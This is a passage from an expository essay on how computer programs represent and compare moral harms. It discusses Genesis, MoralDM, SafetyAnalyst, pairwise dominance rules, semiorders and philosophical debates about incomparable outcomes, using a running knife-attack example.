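| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Score if helpfulness is good | Score if respecting the right to life is good |
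|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the good is helpfulness, each cure counts as 1, each death as −1, and each unchanged patient as 0. If the good is respect for the right to life, anything that involves people without violating that right counts as respecting it, so an unchanged patient is worth as much as a cured one. These definitions give the scores in the last column. The utilitarian module permits only the act with the best total, so it permits only Gamma in the first case and only Alpha in the second.

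Since the facts are identical, the disagreement comes entirely from the definition of good. Neither definition treats being left with a harrowing disease as a harm, though most people would, so a computation can be correct and still omit a harm they would list.

### What people still have to write by hand

Both programs depend on a lot of human preparation, but of different kinds.

| | Genesis | Berreby and colleagues |
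|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A story in simple English | Logical statements about the situation and the available acts |
| Effects of acts | General rules that apply to any story | Effects and preconditions for the acts in each scenario |
| Severity | Only what the choice of words conveys | Numerical weights for people and for values |
| What carries over to a new case | Common-sense rules and concept patterns | Rules about time and causation, and the ethical theories |

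For Genesis, Winston and Holmes wrote about 100 common-sense rules and a few dozen concept patterns. They also prepared about 1,000 stories, most only a few sentences long, because Genesis could not read stories written for people. For this reason they call their results illustrations, not demonstrations. Whoever simplifies a story decides which facts matter, which is part of the work the program is meant to do. A current language model could probably simplify the stories, but the choice of facts would then depend on that model.

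In the medical example, the programmers had to enter how many patients each treatment cures and kills. They also had to enter that the deaths under Gamma make further cures possible, that curing is helpful and killing is the opposite, and that every patient counts equally. The program could not have learned about the transplants by reading a hospital report. But once it has the facts, it can add up harms to different numbers of people, which the Genesis rules above do not do.

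### How descriptions go wrong

Leaving out a single fact can change how a program interprets the rest of a story. In another Genesis story, George shoots Alex, his wife's lover, after Alex brandishes a knife. Genesis classifies the killing as self-defence. When it removes the knife and analyses the story again, it attributes the killing to George's hatred of Alex and classifies it as spiteful violence. Alex dies in both versions, so a list of only the harms that occurred would be the same for both and would omit the harm that Alex seemed about to do.

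Common knowledge is especially easy to leave out because nobody thinks to state it. ConceptNet, a common-sense database that draws on volunteers' contributions, lists 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but has no equivalent of the rule that harming people angers them. Some researchers also discard facts on purpose. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) prompts a language model to reduce a scenario to its main act, such as "to cheat", and to ignore targets, motivations and consequences. That may help sort acts into types, but it would reduce ending A to something like "to twist", leaving no harm to compare.

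The opposite mistake is to count one harm several times. When Fabiano murders Vito, Genesis adds that Vito is dead, that he is incapacitated, that Fabiano has harmed him and that Fabiano has angered him. When Fabiano murders Michael's wife, Alegra, Genesis adds seven elements, because it also records that Fabiano has harmed and angered Michael and that Michael is unhappy. A program that counted these elements would rate Alegra's murder as almost twice as bad as Vito's. Michael's unhappiness is an additional harm, but most of the other elements repeat harms already counted.

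More rules can make the repetition worse. Zhutian Yang extracted about 100 rules about killing from ConceptNet, of which about half seemed usable. Only five were deduction rules. One was already in Genesis, two restated it as the killer taking or ending the victim's life, and the other two closely resembled existing rules about harm. Adding the usable rules to Genesis produced four new elements for each killing in the Mafia story but did not importantly change what Genesis could do.

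A programmer could tell the program to drop any harm that follows from another harm to the same person. This would remove Vito's incapacity and keep Michael's grief. But if a stab wound makes Ana lose the use of her hand and then her job, the program would drop both losses, even though most people would not treat the lost job as a repetition of the wound. The family rule has a different problem. When Michael kills Fabiano, Genesis adds that he harms Fabiano's wife, Maria, who is already dead. The censor rule stops dead people from becoming unhappy, but it doesn't stop Genesis from adding this harm.

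The list of harms also depends on how much detail the writer includes. "Ben stabs Ana" gives one harm, while "Ben cuts Ana's arm, severs a tendon and scars her" gives three, although both sentences might describe the same attack. Genesis can handle some of these cases if the text makes the connection explicit. It reads "In order to murder Vito, Fabiano poisons Vito's food" and records the poisoning as the means of the murder, not as a second crime. If the text has separate sentences for the cut, the tendon and the scar, someone has to decide whether they are three harms or one.

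It is harder to judge how well rules carry over to new stories. The rule that killing makes people dead works in a fairy tale as well as in Shakespeare, and the rule that harm causes anger works for countries as well as for people. But the number of deductions varies. Genesis made 29 from the 18 elements of a story about a cyberattack on Estonia, 28 from the 210 elements of *Hansel and Gretel*, and only 3 from the 55 elements of a Native American creation myth. Winston and Holmes point out that these numbers depend on how the experimenter tells the story, so they don't measure how much Genesis missed. Still, a program with 100 rules will infer nothing about most of the ways people can hurt one another.

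### Descriptions written by language models

Language models could reduce the manual work, because they can turn ordinary sentences into formal statements and already contain much common knowledge. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to translate short stories into an event calculus. For instance, "Mary went to the garden" becomes an event of Mary going to the garden, with a time set by the sentence's position in the story. Another program then learns the necessary rules from questions with known answers, so nobody has to write that a person who moves to a place is there afterwards.

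They tested this on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks about simple stories. The system answered every question correctly on 15 tasks without human help. With some help, it also reached 100% on a counting task and 97.8% on a task about the positions of objects. It failed to learn rules for the other three. The translation was correct for all 20 tasks, so a newer language model would not necessarily have done better. The difficulty was learning the rules, partly because some tasks relied on several unstated facts, such as that someone who receives a gift then owns it. A program would need a similar inference to notice that Ana no longer has her savings. These stories are also much simpler than moral ones. Each task has 4 characters, 6 places and 3 objects, and the stories are about moving around and carrying things.

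*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to extracting harms. Its system predicts what could happen if an AI model complied with a user's request. A language model lists everyone the response might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels each effect with its likelihood, severity and immediacy, and sorts harmful effects into categories such as physical harm, property harm and loss of liberty. The system then weights the effects and adds them up.

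On public tests of whether a request is unsafe, the system had an average F1 of 0.81, while existing moderation systems scored below 0.72. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right, and its maximum is 1.) These scores measure only the final verdicts, and a good verdict is weak evidence that the list of harms behind it is good. Different language models listed different numbers of effects, yet in a test on 300 requests, with weights fitted separately to each model's lists, F1 was between 0.88 and 0.92 for all four models.

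The lists are also long. On average the models listed more than 10 affected parties per request, with at least 3 actions for each party and at least 3 effects for each action, for a total of roughly 90 effects or more. Because the system adds up the effects, any harm listed twice under different names counts twice. When Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 requests that people or datasets had already labelled harmful or benign, minor harms counted for almost nothing and the three higher levels of severity counted equally. The result resembles the Pyrrhic victory fix, with a threshold in place of degrees. That may be enough to decide whether to answer a request, but it would not help a program choose between a serious injury and a death.

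In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), Gemma-4 31B finds moral dilemmas in a text and translates each situation and its two competing duties into logic for a solver, rather than listing the harms. The translation might include a duty to protect Ana and a duty not to hurt Ben, but not the stab wound or the bruise. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) avoid the extraction problem in *CORDA*, a set of moral dilemmas for testing language models, by writing out the consequences of every option themselves.

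People often still check the translation. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) combines Gemini-based agents with human annotators to turn moral answers into logic. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model drafts ethical rules for a planning program, and users review both the rules and the resulting code because the drafts may be inconsistent.

The system in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) automates more of the checking. A language model writes an answer set program from a plain description of a problem, without hand-written knowledge of the subject. A solver runs the program, and the model accepts the result or revises the code depending on the output. This can expose a contradiction or a rule that doesn't run, but is less likely to expose a missing harm, because a description of ending D that omits the knife is still consistent.

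The accuracy of such descriptions is hard to measure because there is often more than one correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) gives examples in which the OpenAI model o3-mini translated a sentence into logic acceptably, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the reference answer was imprecise. In one case, o3-mini's translation stated that *Westworld* is a television series and the reference answer did not. A test of harm extraction would have the same problem if one annotator wrote "stab wound" and another wrote "cut arm, severed tendon, scar". Before scoring a program against the annotators' lists, the researchers would have to decide which differences in wording reflect differences in harm.

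## Comparing outcomes harm by harm, without numbers

Once a program has a list of component harms for each outcome, it can compare the outcomes by comparing the lists. Holmes calls this method purely qualitative and human-like, and accepts that it leaves many pairs of outcomes incomparable.

To work this way, a program needs a ranking of single harms and a rule that extends the ranking to lists. The ranking can have gaps. For the knife story, suppose that a programmer enters just one judgement, that a stab wound is worse than a bruise, and leaves lost savings unranked against both. The rule below is a standard construction in mathematics and economics, and may differ from the one in Holmes's program:

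> Outcome X is at least as bad as outcome Y if each harm in Y can be paired with a different harm in X that is at least as bad.

X is worse than Y when this holds in that direction but not in reverse, a relation called dominance. For the four endings' lists of harms, the rule gives these results:

| X | Y | Is X at least as bad as Y? | Is Y at least as bad as X? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | Yes: B's stab wound pairs with C's | No: C has two harms and B has only one | C is worse |
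| B | A | Yes: A's bruise pairs with B's stab wound | No: a bruise is less bad than a stab wound | B is worse |
| C | A | Yes: A's bruise pairs with C's | No: C has two harms and A has only one | C is worse |
| D | A, B or C | No: the programmer ranked lost savings against neither injury | No, for the same reason | Incomparable |

A single judgement about harms has produced three rankings of outcomes. The program didn't need to check the third, because the rule is transitive whenever the ranking of single harms is. Suppose that X is at least as bad as Y, and Y is at least as bad as Z. Then every harm in Z is paired with a harm in Y that is at least as bad, which is paired with a harm in X that is at least as bad. Different harms in Z have different partners in Y, and those have different partners in X, so no two harms in Z end up with the same partner in X. In the story, A's bruise is paired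 with B's stab wound, which is paired with C's stab wound.

The rule rarely produces a tie, because two outcomes tie only if each harm on one list can be paired with an equally bad harm on the other. If each outcome is at least as bad as the other, their lists must be the same length. Following the pairings back and forth from any harm then eventually leads back to that harm, so all the harms along the way must be equally bad. The program therefore won't record B and D as tied just because it can't rank them, which is the mistake that led to unsupported rankings in the first section.

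### Finding the pairs

A program that pairs each harm with the first available partner can miss a valid pairing. Suppose it compares C with an identical copy. If it first pairs the bruise in one list with the stab wound in the other, only a bruise is left to pair with the remaining stab wound, and the program wrongly reports that C is not as bad as itself.

The usual solution is to treat this as a matching problem. The program links each harm in Y to every harm in X that is at least as bad, then adds pairs one at a time. When a harm in Y has no free partner, the program checks whether it can free one by changing an earlier pair. In the example, it pairs the bruise in Y with the bruise in X instead, which frees the stab wound. Two lists of ten harms have over 3.6 million complete pairings, but this method needs at most ten searches, each through at most 100 links.

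When no pairing exists, Hall's theorem guarantees that some group of harms in Y has too few possible partners in X, and the program can report that group as the reason. For example, one stab wound doesn't count as at least as bad as two bruises because the two bruises have only one possible partner between them.

### The same rule for bundles of goods

Economists use this rule, with good and bad reversed, to compare bundles of objects when they know only how a person ranks the single objects. In *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) use it to divide objects fairly among people who have ranked them. They call it the responsive set extension and build it from two principles: a bundle gets better when an object is added, and when an object is replaced with one the person prefers. For harms, an outcome gets worse when a harm is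 added, and when a harm is replaced with a worse one.

Aziz and colleagues prove that pairing gives the same results as two other tests. In terms of harms, the first test is that X is at least as bad as Y if, wherever one draws a line in the ranking, X has at least as many harms on or above the line as Y does. The second test gives each harm a score that fits the ranking and adds up the scores for each outcome. X is at least as bad as Y if its total is no lower than Y's under every set of scores that fits the ranking.

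The rule ranks two outcomes only when everyone who accepts the ranking of single harms, and adds up harms, would have to agree on which is worse. In the numerical test, if a stab wound scores 10 and a bruise scores 1, C totals 11 and B totals 10. C's total is higher than B's for any other positive scores too. D's total depends on the score for lost savings, which could be 5 or 50, so D is better than B on some scores and worse on others.

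Aziz and colleagues assume a complete ranking of single objects, but pairing and the numerical test also agree when the ranking has gaps. If the pairing fails, Hall's theorem supplies a group of harms in Y with too few partners in X. Give a score of 1 to every harm at least as bad as something in that group, and 0 to all others. Y's total is now higher than X's, so at least one set of scores disagrees with the claim that X is at least as bad. (Adding tiny amounts to the scores can separate harms that should not tie, without changing the result.)

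Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, study a version of this matching for partial rankings, although they compare likelihoods rather than harms. One event is at least as likely as another if each way the second could happen can be matched with a separate, at least as likely way the first could happen. They prove that this rule obeys exactly the same logical laws as using a set of probability measures and counting one event as at least as likely as another only when every measure agrees.

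They also explain why no two items can share a partner. An older rule allows sharing, which fails for probability because many unlikely possibilities can add up to a likely one. The older rule fails for harms too. If C's bruise and stab wound could both pair with B's stab wound, C would be no worse than B. By the same reasoning, stabbing ten people would be no worse than stabbing one.

Programmers also have to choose how to define "worse". They can check "at least as bad" in both directions, or they can require every harm in Y to have a strictly worse partner in X. *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* (2014), which lets harms share partners, notes that the two definitions agree when the ranking of single items is complete. They can disagree when the ranking has gaps, which is the case the paper mainly covers. Suppose the ranking doesn't compare being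 stabbed with losing one's savings, and Ana is stabbed and robbed of her savings in one ending but only robbed in another. The first ending is worse if the program checks both directions, but not under the stricter definition, because neither of its harms ranks as strictly worse than the lost savings.

### Missing verdicts and wrong ones

The rule can't determine whether many small harms outweigh one large one. That is reasonable for a thousand bruises and a stab wound, but the rule can't compare even two bruises with a stab wound. If Cara twists both of Ben's arms and leaves a bruise on each, almost everyone would readily judge that the stabbing would have been worse, but the program can no longer establish this, so it can't excuse her.

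The result also depends on how detailed the description is. If the list breaks a stab wound into a cut, a severed tendon and a scar, and each ranks as worse than a bruise, the stabbing counts as worse than one, two or three bruises.

We can reach more verdicts without assigning any scores if we make an assumption about the gaps between harms. *Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) studies such assumptions for goods, and notes that for chores it makes sense to assume that people care more about avoiding the worst item than about getting the best one. If we similarly assume that the step from a bruise to a stab wound is at least as large as the step from no harm to a bruise, then a stab wound is at least as bad as two bruises, which settles Cara's case.

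But the assumption has the odd consequence that the number of bruises a stab wound outweighs depends partly on how many kinds of harm the programmer thought of. If the programmer inserts a broken finger between a bruise and a stab wound, and each step is at least as large as the one below it, a stab wound is at least as bad as three bruises. Each further kind of harm in between adds another bruise.

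The rule also ignores who suffers a harm. An ending in which Ben has a bruise ties with one in which Ana has the same bruise, although most people would prefer that the attacker got it. The programmer can solve this by ranking "a bruise to an attacker" as less bad than "a bruise to a victim". However, with 50 kinds of harm and three roles (attacker, victim and bystander), the ranking grows from 50 entries to 150, and the number of pairs to compare grows from 1,225 to 11,175. Some of those pairs are hard to rank. For instance, deciding whether a broken wrist for an attacker is worse than a bruise for a victim is close to deciding how much force self-defence allows.

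In other cases the rule gives a bad verdict. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (2022), which calls the rule pairwise dominance and credits it to Brams and Straffin (1979), points out that it rules out complementarities, where the value of one item depends on what comes with it. Harms often interact in this way. Suppose that losing a hand ranks as worse than losing the sight of one eye. The rule then ranks losing a hand and the sight of one eye as worse than losing the sight of both eyes, because both outcomes include the loss of one eye's sight, and losing a hand ranks as worse than losing the sight of the other eye. Many people would rather lose the hand and keep some sight. The programmer could add blindness as a separate harm, but would have to anticipate every such combination.

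### MoralDM and protected values

The matching rule treats a death like any other harm that ranks above a bruise. Psychologists have found that people treat some things, such as human life, as protected or sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. People who hold such values pay less attention to quantities and often prefer doing nothing to an act that would violate them, even when doing nothing leads to more harm overall.

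*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, an early program built to reproduce this behaviour. In one of its test cases, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original study tended not to divert it.

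MoralDM uses numbers but deliberately makes them less precise. A language system, with some human help, first translates a simplified English version of the story into logic. Rules then check whether a protected value is at stake, and the program adds up the consequences of each choice. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, while doing nothing scores −900.

The program next checks whether the two scores are close. They count as close if they differ by no more than *k* times the larger of their absolute values, where *k* is between 0 and 1. A higher *k* makes the program less sensitive to quantities. MoralDM raises *k* when a protected value is involved and adjusts it to the causal structure of the story.

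What it does next depends on the result:

- If no protected value is involved, it chooses the option with the higher score.
- If a protected value is involved and the scores are close, it chooses the option that doesn't violate the value.
- If a protected value is involved but the scores are far apart, it chooses the option with the higher score.

Dehghani and colleagues' explanation of their main example, the convoy case, is wrong as it stands, because the formula in their paper doesn't give the result they report. They say that *k* rises from 0 to 1, so the scores become close and the program leaves the convoy alone. But the scores, 900 and −900, differ by 1,800, and the limit is only 900 even when *k* is 1. The scores should therefore count as far apart, and the program should divert the convoy. Perhaps the software handled minus signs differently.

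A second part of MoralDM reasons by analogy. It compares the structure of a new story with stories it has already solved, and copies the decision that the most similar cases support. It can solve the convoy case by comparing it with a case about road-safety funds that save 50 lives a year in one area but could save 200 in another. MoralDM had decided not to move the funds, so it decides not to redirect the convoy either. It uses an analogy only if the scores in both cases are related in the same way, and it follows the rules if the analogy conflicts with them.

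Dehghani and colleagues first tested the program on eight scenarios from two psychological studies, by Ritov and Baron (1999) and Waldmann and Dieterich (2007). It made the same choice as most participants in all eight. The second test used all 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron, and the program matched people in 11. Analogy alone also got 11 right and the rules alone got eight, so adding the rules to analogy didn't improve the score. In a scenario about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule that marked the land as a protected value for Israelis, but it found a similar case about a nature reserve.

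A program that always chose the option with the lower total would also have got a perfect score on the first test, because people had chosen that option in all eight scenarios. In the second test, the language system couldn't translate eight of the 12 scenarios, so the researchers had to encode them by hand. Blurring the numbers is compatible with what people chose in these dilemmas, but the tests don't establish when people stop blurring them. That would require both cases where people blur the numbers and cases where they don't.

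### A successor that compares structure

Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, extended MoralDM and tested it on a more balanced set of problems. They left out some available dilemmas because the right answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a system could score well by chance. Instead they used eight problems from Waldmann and Dieterich, in four pairs that are easy to confuse.

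In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the second, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. Either act would kill one person and save nine, yet participants generally accepted the first and rejected the second. The matching rule can't distinguish the two cases, since both lists contain one death. The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harm as a side effect of preventing a greater one, but not as the means of preventing it.

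The new system first uses a little rule-based reasoning to check whether a choice violates a protected value, whether it affects a significantly larger group, and whether it uses a harm as a means. It then looks for similar solved cases. It merges similar cases into generalisations and ignores facts that appear in too few of those cases, so that superficial details such as the restaurant don't determine which cases match.

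Blass and Forbus tested the system on each of the eight problems, using every possible selection of the other seven as solved examples. The system did better with more examples. Searching the generalisations worked as well as comparing the problem with every stored case, which would be impractical for a large memory. Dehghani and colleagues also varied the number of solved cases in a third test in 2008, where analogy alone reached at most 75%.

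These figures need careful interpretation. The new system rejects any analogy that contradicts its existing knowledge, so on these problems it could fail to answer but could not give a wrong answer. Each solved example also came with the correct choice and a statement of the facts that justified it. The experiment is good evidence that the system can find a relevant precedent when someone has already marked what makes it relevant.

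The successor ranks outcomes more crudely than MoralDM. It records only whether one group is significantly larger, so it represents saving nine people and losing one the same way as saving 1,000 and losing 100. It also drops MoralDM's requirement that the scores in two cases be related in the same way. It did better on the bomb problems because it represents how the harm happens, which is information about the act as well as the outcome.

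### Preferences over good and bad facts

Unlike the lists of harms so far, the formal model in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2016) also includes benefits. It represents a state of the world as a list of facts, each with two opposed values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". An artificial agent sorts the facts that result from each decision into positive and negative ones, and has a strict, transitive preference between sets of facts.

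On their consequentialist test, one decision is better than another only if both its positive facts and its negative facts are preferable. The better decision is then acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If either condition fails, both decisions are undetermined. For example, switching a runaway trolley onto another track leaves five people alive instead of one, and one dead instead of five, so switching meets both conditions.

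With the double condition, the agent doesn't have to weigh benefits against harms, but it often gets no answer. Of the three experimental treatments in the previous section, Gamma cures and kills the most patients, Alpha cures and kills the fewest, and Beta is in between on both. If cures are the positive facts and deaths the negative ones, no treatment beats any other on both counts, so all three are undetermined. Berreby and colleagues could choose between them only because their program added cures and deaths together.

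Bonnemains and colleagues compare benefits with harms in a different part of the model, which tests whether the bad effects of a decision are proportional to the good ones. They start with judgements about single facts and offer two ways to extend them to sets of facts. The democratic criterion requires every bad fact to be proportional to at least one good fact. The elitist criterion requires every good fact to have at least one bad fact that is proportional to it.

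In their example, Sam wants a sweet. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He considers the guilt proportional to having the sweet, but not the punishment. The theft therefore fails the democratic criterion because of the punishment, but passes the elitist one because of the guilt. Buying the sweet passes both. Killing the seller fails both, because Sam will go to jail and never have sweets again.

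Both criteria can approve actions they shouldn't. The democratic one lets several bad facts be matched with the same good fact, so any number of small harms can be proportional to a single benefit. The elitist one can ignore the worst facts. If Sam also felt guilty about killing the seller, and still considered guilt proportional to a sweet, the murder would pass. The seller's death isn't on the list of bad facts, because the model defines facts as positive or negative from the agent's point of view.

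In a later version of the model, described in *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) extend preferences between single facts to sets of facts. They warn that the extended preference may lose properties such as transitivity, depending on how the designer builds it. They also try to handle facts that are hard to compare, such as human lives and strategic goods, by grouping facts into fields and ranking the fields. When the agent can't compare two facts directly, it uses the ranking of their fields.

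Fields would give the knife story a complete but implausible ordering. If bodily harm is a more important field than property, any injury that the programmer hasn't ranked against the loss of Ana's savings counts as worse than that loss. D becomes better than A, so the program would rank Ben taking everything Ana has saved as better than Cara bruising his arm. Reversing the two fields would make the loss of Ana's savings worse than the stabbing. Finer fields, such as "serious injury" and "minor injury", would help, but sorting harms into them requires many of the comparisons that the fields were meant to avoid.

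Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Their test can't distinguish switching the trolley from pushing a man in front of it, so they add separate tests for duties and double effect. They assume the agent knows every effect of its decisions and that all human lives count equally. They also note that preferences change with the situation. Someone might accept a hurt foot to save a falling crystal glass, but not a cut finger to get back a ring. They compared the tests on three dilemmas, but they didn't check the verdicts against people's judgements or explain how a designer should obtain the preferences.

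## What to do when neither outcome is better

Comparing endings harm by harm leaves gaps. One of them is between B, in which Ben stabs Ana, and D, in which she gives him her savings. What a program should do about a gap depends on the reason for it, and there are four main possibilities:

- The outcomes are equally good. The program can pick either one or toss a coin.
- The program lacks information. It may not know how deep the wound is or how much Ana had saved, so it should try to find out.
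- "Better" is vague. The program has all the facts, but the word isn't precise enough to settle this pair, just as "tall" doesn't settle whether a man of 180 cm is tall.
- The outcomes are incomparable, even with all the facts and a precise meaning of "better".

Many programs can't distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones. Pareto optimisation, a common technique for pursuing several goals at once, discards an option only if another is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that if the options are preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, this technique keeps both, since only the second provides cake. It can also keep both options when they are equally good overall or incomparable. Bonnemains and colleagues' test of consequences has the same weakness, because it labels all such pairs "undetermined".

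### The small-improvement argument

To make B and D a close contest, suppose that Ana's savings are $10,000 and that her wound will heal within two months. Many people would find it hard to say which ending is better. That might be because the two are equally bad, but there is a way to test this. Consider a slightly milder robbery, D+, in which Ben drops $100 on his way out and Ana gets it back. Someone might then accept three claims:

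1. Neither B nor D is better than the other.
2. D+ is better than D.
3. D+ is not better than B.

If B and D were equally good, anything better than D would also be better than B, so D+ would be better than B. This contradicts the third claim, so B and D can't be equally good. Since neither is better, they must be incomparable.

The third claim is plausible because people who can't choose between a stab wound and losing $10,000 are unlikely to find the choice easy once the loss is $9,900. In a real tie, such as if Ana had to have a bruise on either her left arm or her right, an extra $100 would decide the matter. According to *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022), decision theorists were discussing a similar argument about preferences in the 1950s, and the philosopher Joseph Raz made it a test for incomparable options in 1986.

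No assignment of utilities can reproduce all three claims. The first requires B and D to have the same utility, and the second requires D+ to have a higher one, so D+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third. A programmer who wants to know whether people think this way has to ask about both B and D+, and recording their choices isn't enough. Wang notes that someone who picks an option may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after further thought.

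### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

People may hesitate over the $100 only because they don't know whether one ending is better or the two are equal. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop paper, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. If you taste two very different teas, you are the authority on which tastes better to you right now. You can still find that neither does, and that slightly improving one doesn't make it taste better than the other.

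Chang concedes that such cases tend to be trivial, but sees no reason why more important choices couldn't be hard in the same way. That seems right, though it doesn't show that any particular choice is hard in that way. Nobody can be sure how well Ana will recover, so ignorance could explain at least some of the hesitation over B and D.

The philosopher John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. A $100 robbery is clearly better than a given stabbing and a $1 million robbery is clearly worse, but there is no obvious amount in between at which the verdict changes. Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* compares this to asking which colours are redder than a certain reddish orange. He treats a vague word as a collection of precise versions, or sharpenings, and counts a claim as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. One sharpening of "better" might put the change at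 $8,000 and another at $15,000. On each sharpening, D is better than B, worse than B or exactly as good, so the two are always comparable, even though it is unsettled which of the three relations holds.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definitely false that D is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than D. B then seems to have the advantage, and the principle says this makes B definitely better. If that is right, there can't be a zone of true incomparability with vague borders, because the principle would make one outcome definitely better in each borderline case.

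Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but doesn't care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

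Chang rejects the vagueness explanation because people can settle a vague case by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a vehicle counts as a bus, they can decide that it does. But it would be wrong to settle a child's foster placement by picking a definition of "best interests" at random. This argument seems unconvincing, since stipulation can be just as inappropriate for a vague word when a lot depends on it. A judge, for example, shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether a borderline act counts as "cruel".

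Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two things are on a par when they are very different, each is better in some respects, and they are still close in overall value. Andersson and Herlitz describe Chang's main argument, which compares a novelist with a poet. Applied to the knife story, it starts with a robbery so large that it is clearly worse than the stabbing. The sum stolen then falls by a dollar at a time until it reaches $10,000. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so D and B must still be comparable. If neither is better and they aren't equal, they must be related in some other way.

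Critics have questioned the argument partly because it resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so that a single grain ends up being a heap. Chang calls things "incomparable" only if they stand in no positive relation at all. Many philosophers use the word more broadly, so that it covers things on a par too.

### Three ways to store a ranking with gaps

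A program needs some way to store these cases, whichever explanation is right. Suppose the programmer has added the judgement that losing one's savings is worse than a bruise, which makes A better than every other ending. The simplest representation is a partial order, a transitive ranking that is allowed to have gaps:

| Ending | Better than | No ranking against |
|---|---|---|
| A | D+, D, B, C | – |
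| D+ | D | B, C |
| D | – | B, C |
| B | C | D+, D |
| C | – | D+, D |

This reproduces the small-improvement pattern, because D+ ranks above D but B isn't ranked against either of them. However, it doesn't record why a pair is unranked, so the programmer would have to store the reason separately.

The second representation is a set of complete rankings. One ending counts as better than another only if every ranking places it higher. Suppose the set has two rankings. The first gives the savings less weight, and its order from best to worst is A, D+, D, B, C. The second gives them more weight, and its order is A, B, C, D+, D.

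| Pair | First ranking | Second ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D+ and D | D+ | D+ | D+ is better |
| B and C | B | B | B is better |
| D and B | D | B | No verdict |
| D+ and B | D+ | B | No verdict |

These results match the partial order, but the set contains more information. The partial order allows B to fall between D+ and D, but neither ranking in the set puts it there.

Broome would treat the members of the set as ways of making a vague word precise, while the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz would treat them as permissible preferences. In Rabinowicz's view, one thing is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Andersson and Herlitz report that he also allows preferences with gaps, which makes 15 different relations between two things possible.

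Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek liken the set to a jury whose members somewhat disagree. Wang suggests building such a jury from several reward models (programs that score options), each with slightly different weights for the same goals. A small improvement to one option wouldn't make every model score it above the other, so the system would pass the small-improvement test. Wang hasn't tested this idea. Someone would also have to decide which weights are admissible, and that decision would create precise borders of its own. If the changeover points run from $8,000 to $15,000, the system ranks a robbery of $7,999 as better than the stabbing but doesn't rank one of $8,001 against it.

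The third representation, a semiorder, gives every outcome a utility but ignores differences within a margin of error. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to model preferences like those in the example of the 1,000 cups of coffee. MoralDM's check for whether two scores are close works similarly, except that its margin grows with the scores. With a margin of 3, the endings might look like this:

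| Ending | Utility | Better than | No ranking against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | D+, D, B, C | – |
| D+ | −9 | – | D, B, C |
| D | −10 | – | D+, B, C |
| B | −11 | – | D+, D, C |
| C | −12 | – | D+, D, B |

The program no longer reaches two easy verdicts, that D+ is better than D and that B is better than C. Changing the numbers can't solve this. If D+ beats D and B beats C, each by more than the margin, the two differences add up to more than twice the margin. The difference between D+ and C plus the difference between B and D gives the same total, so at least one of those must also exceed the margin, and the program would have to rank D+ above C or B above D. A semiorder suits small differences of one kind, such as pressure on Ben's arm, but not outcomes that contain different kinds of harm.

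### Gambles between incomparable outcomes

The choice of representation can also change the verdict when outcomes are uncertain. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use this to argue against incomparability. Their example is about careers, but it also works for stabbings and robberies. Suppose Ben has two victims, Ana and Eve, each with savings of $10,000, and a coin decides what happens to them:

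| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | He stabs Ana and robs Eve | He robs Ana and stabs Eve |
| Gamble 2 | He robs both, but each gets $100 back | He stabs both |

The second gamble is better for both women, and surely better overall, even if stabbing and robbery are incomparable. Each woman has a 50% chance of being stabbed in both gambles, and if Ben robs her instead, she loses $100 less in the second. If stabbing and robbery are incomparable, each possible result of the first gamble is incomparable with each possible result of the second, so comparing only the results would seem to show that neither gamble is better.

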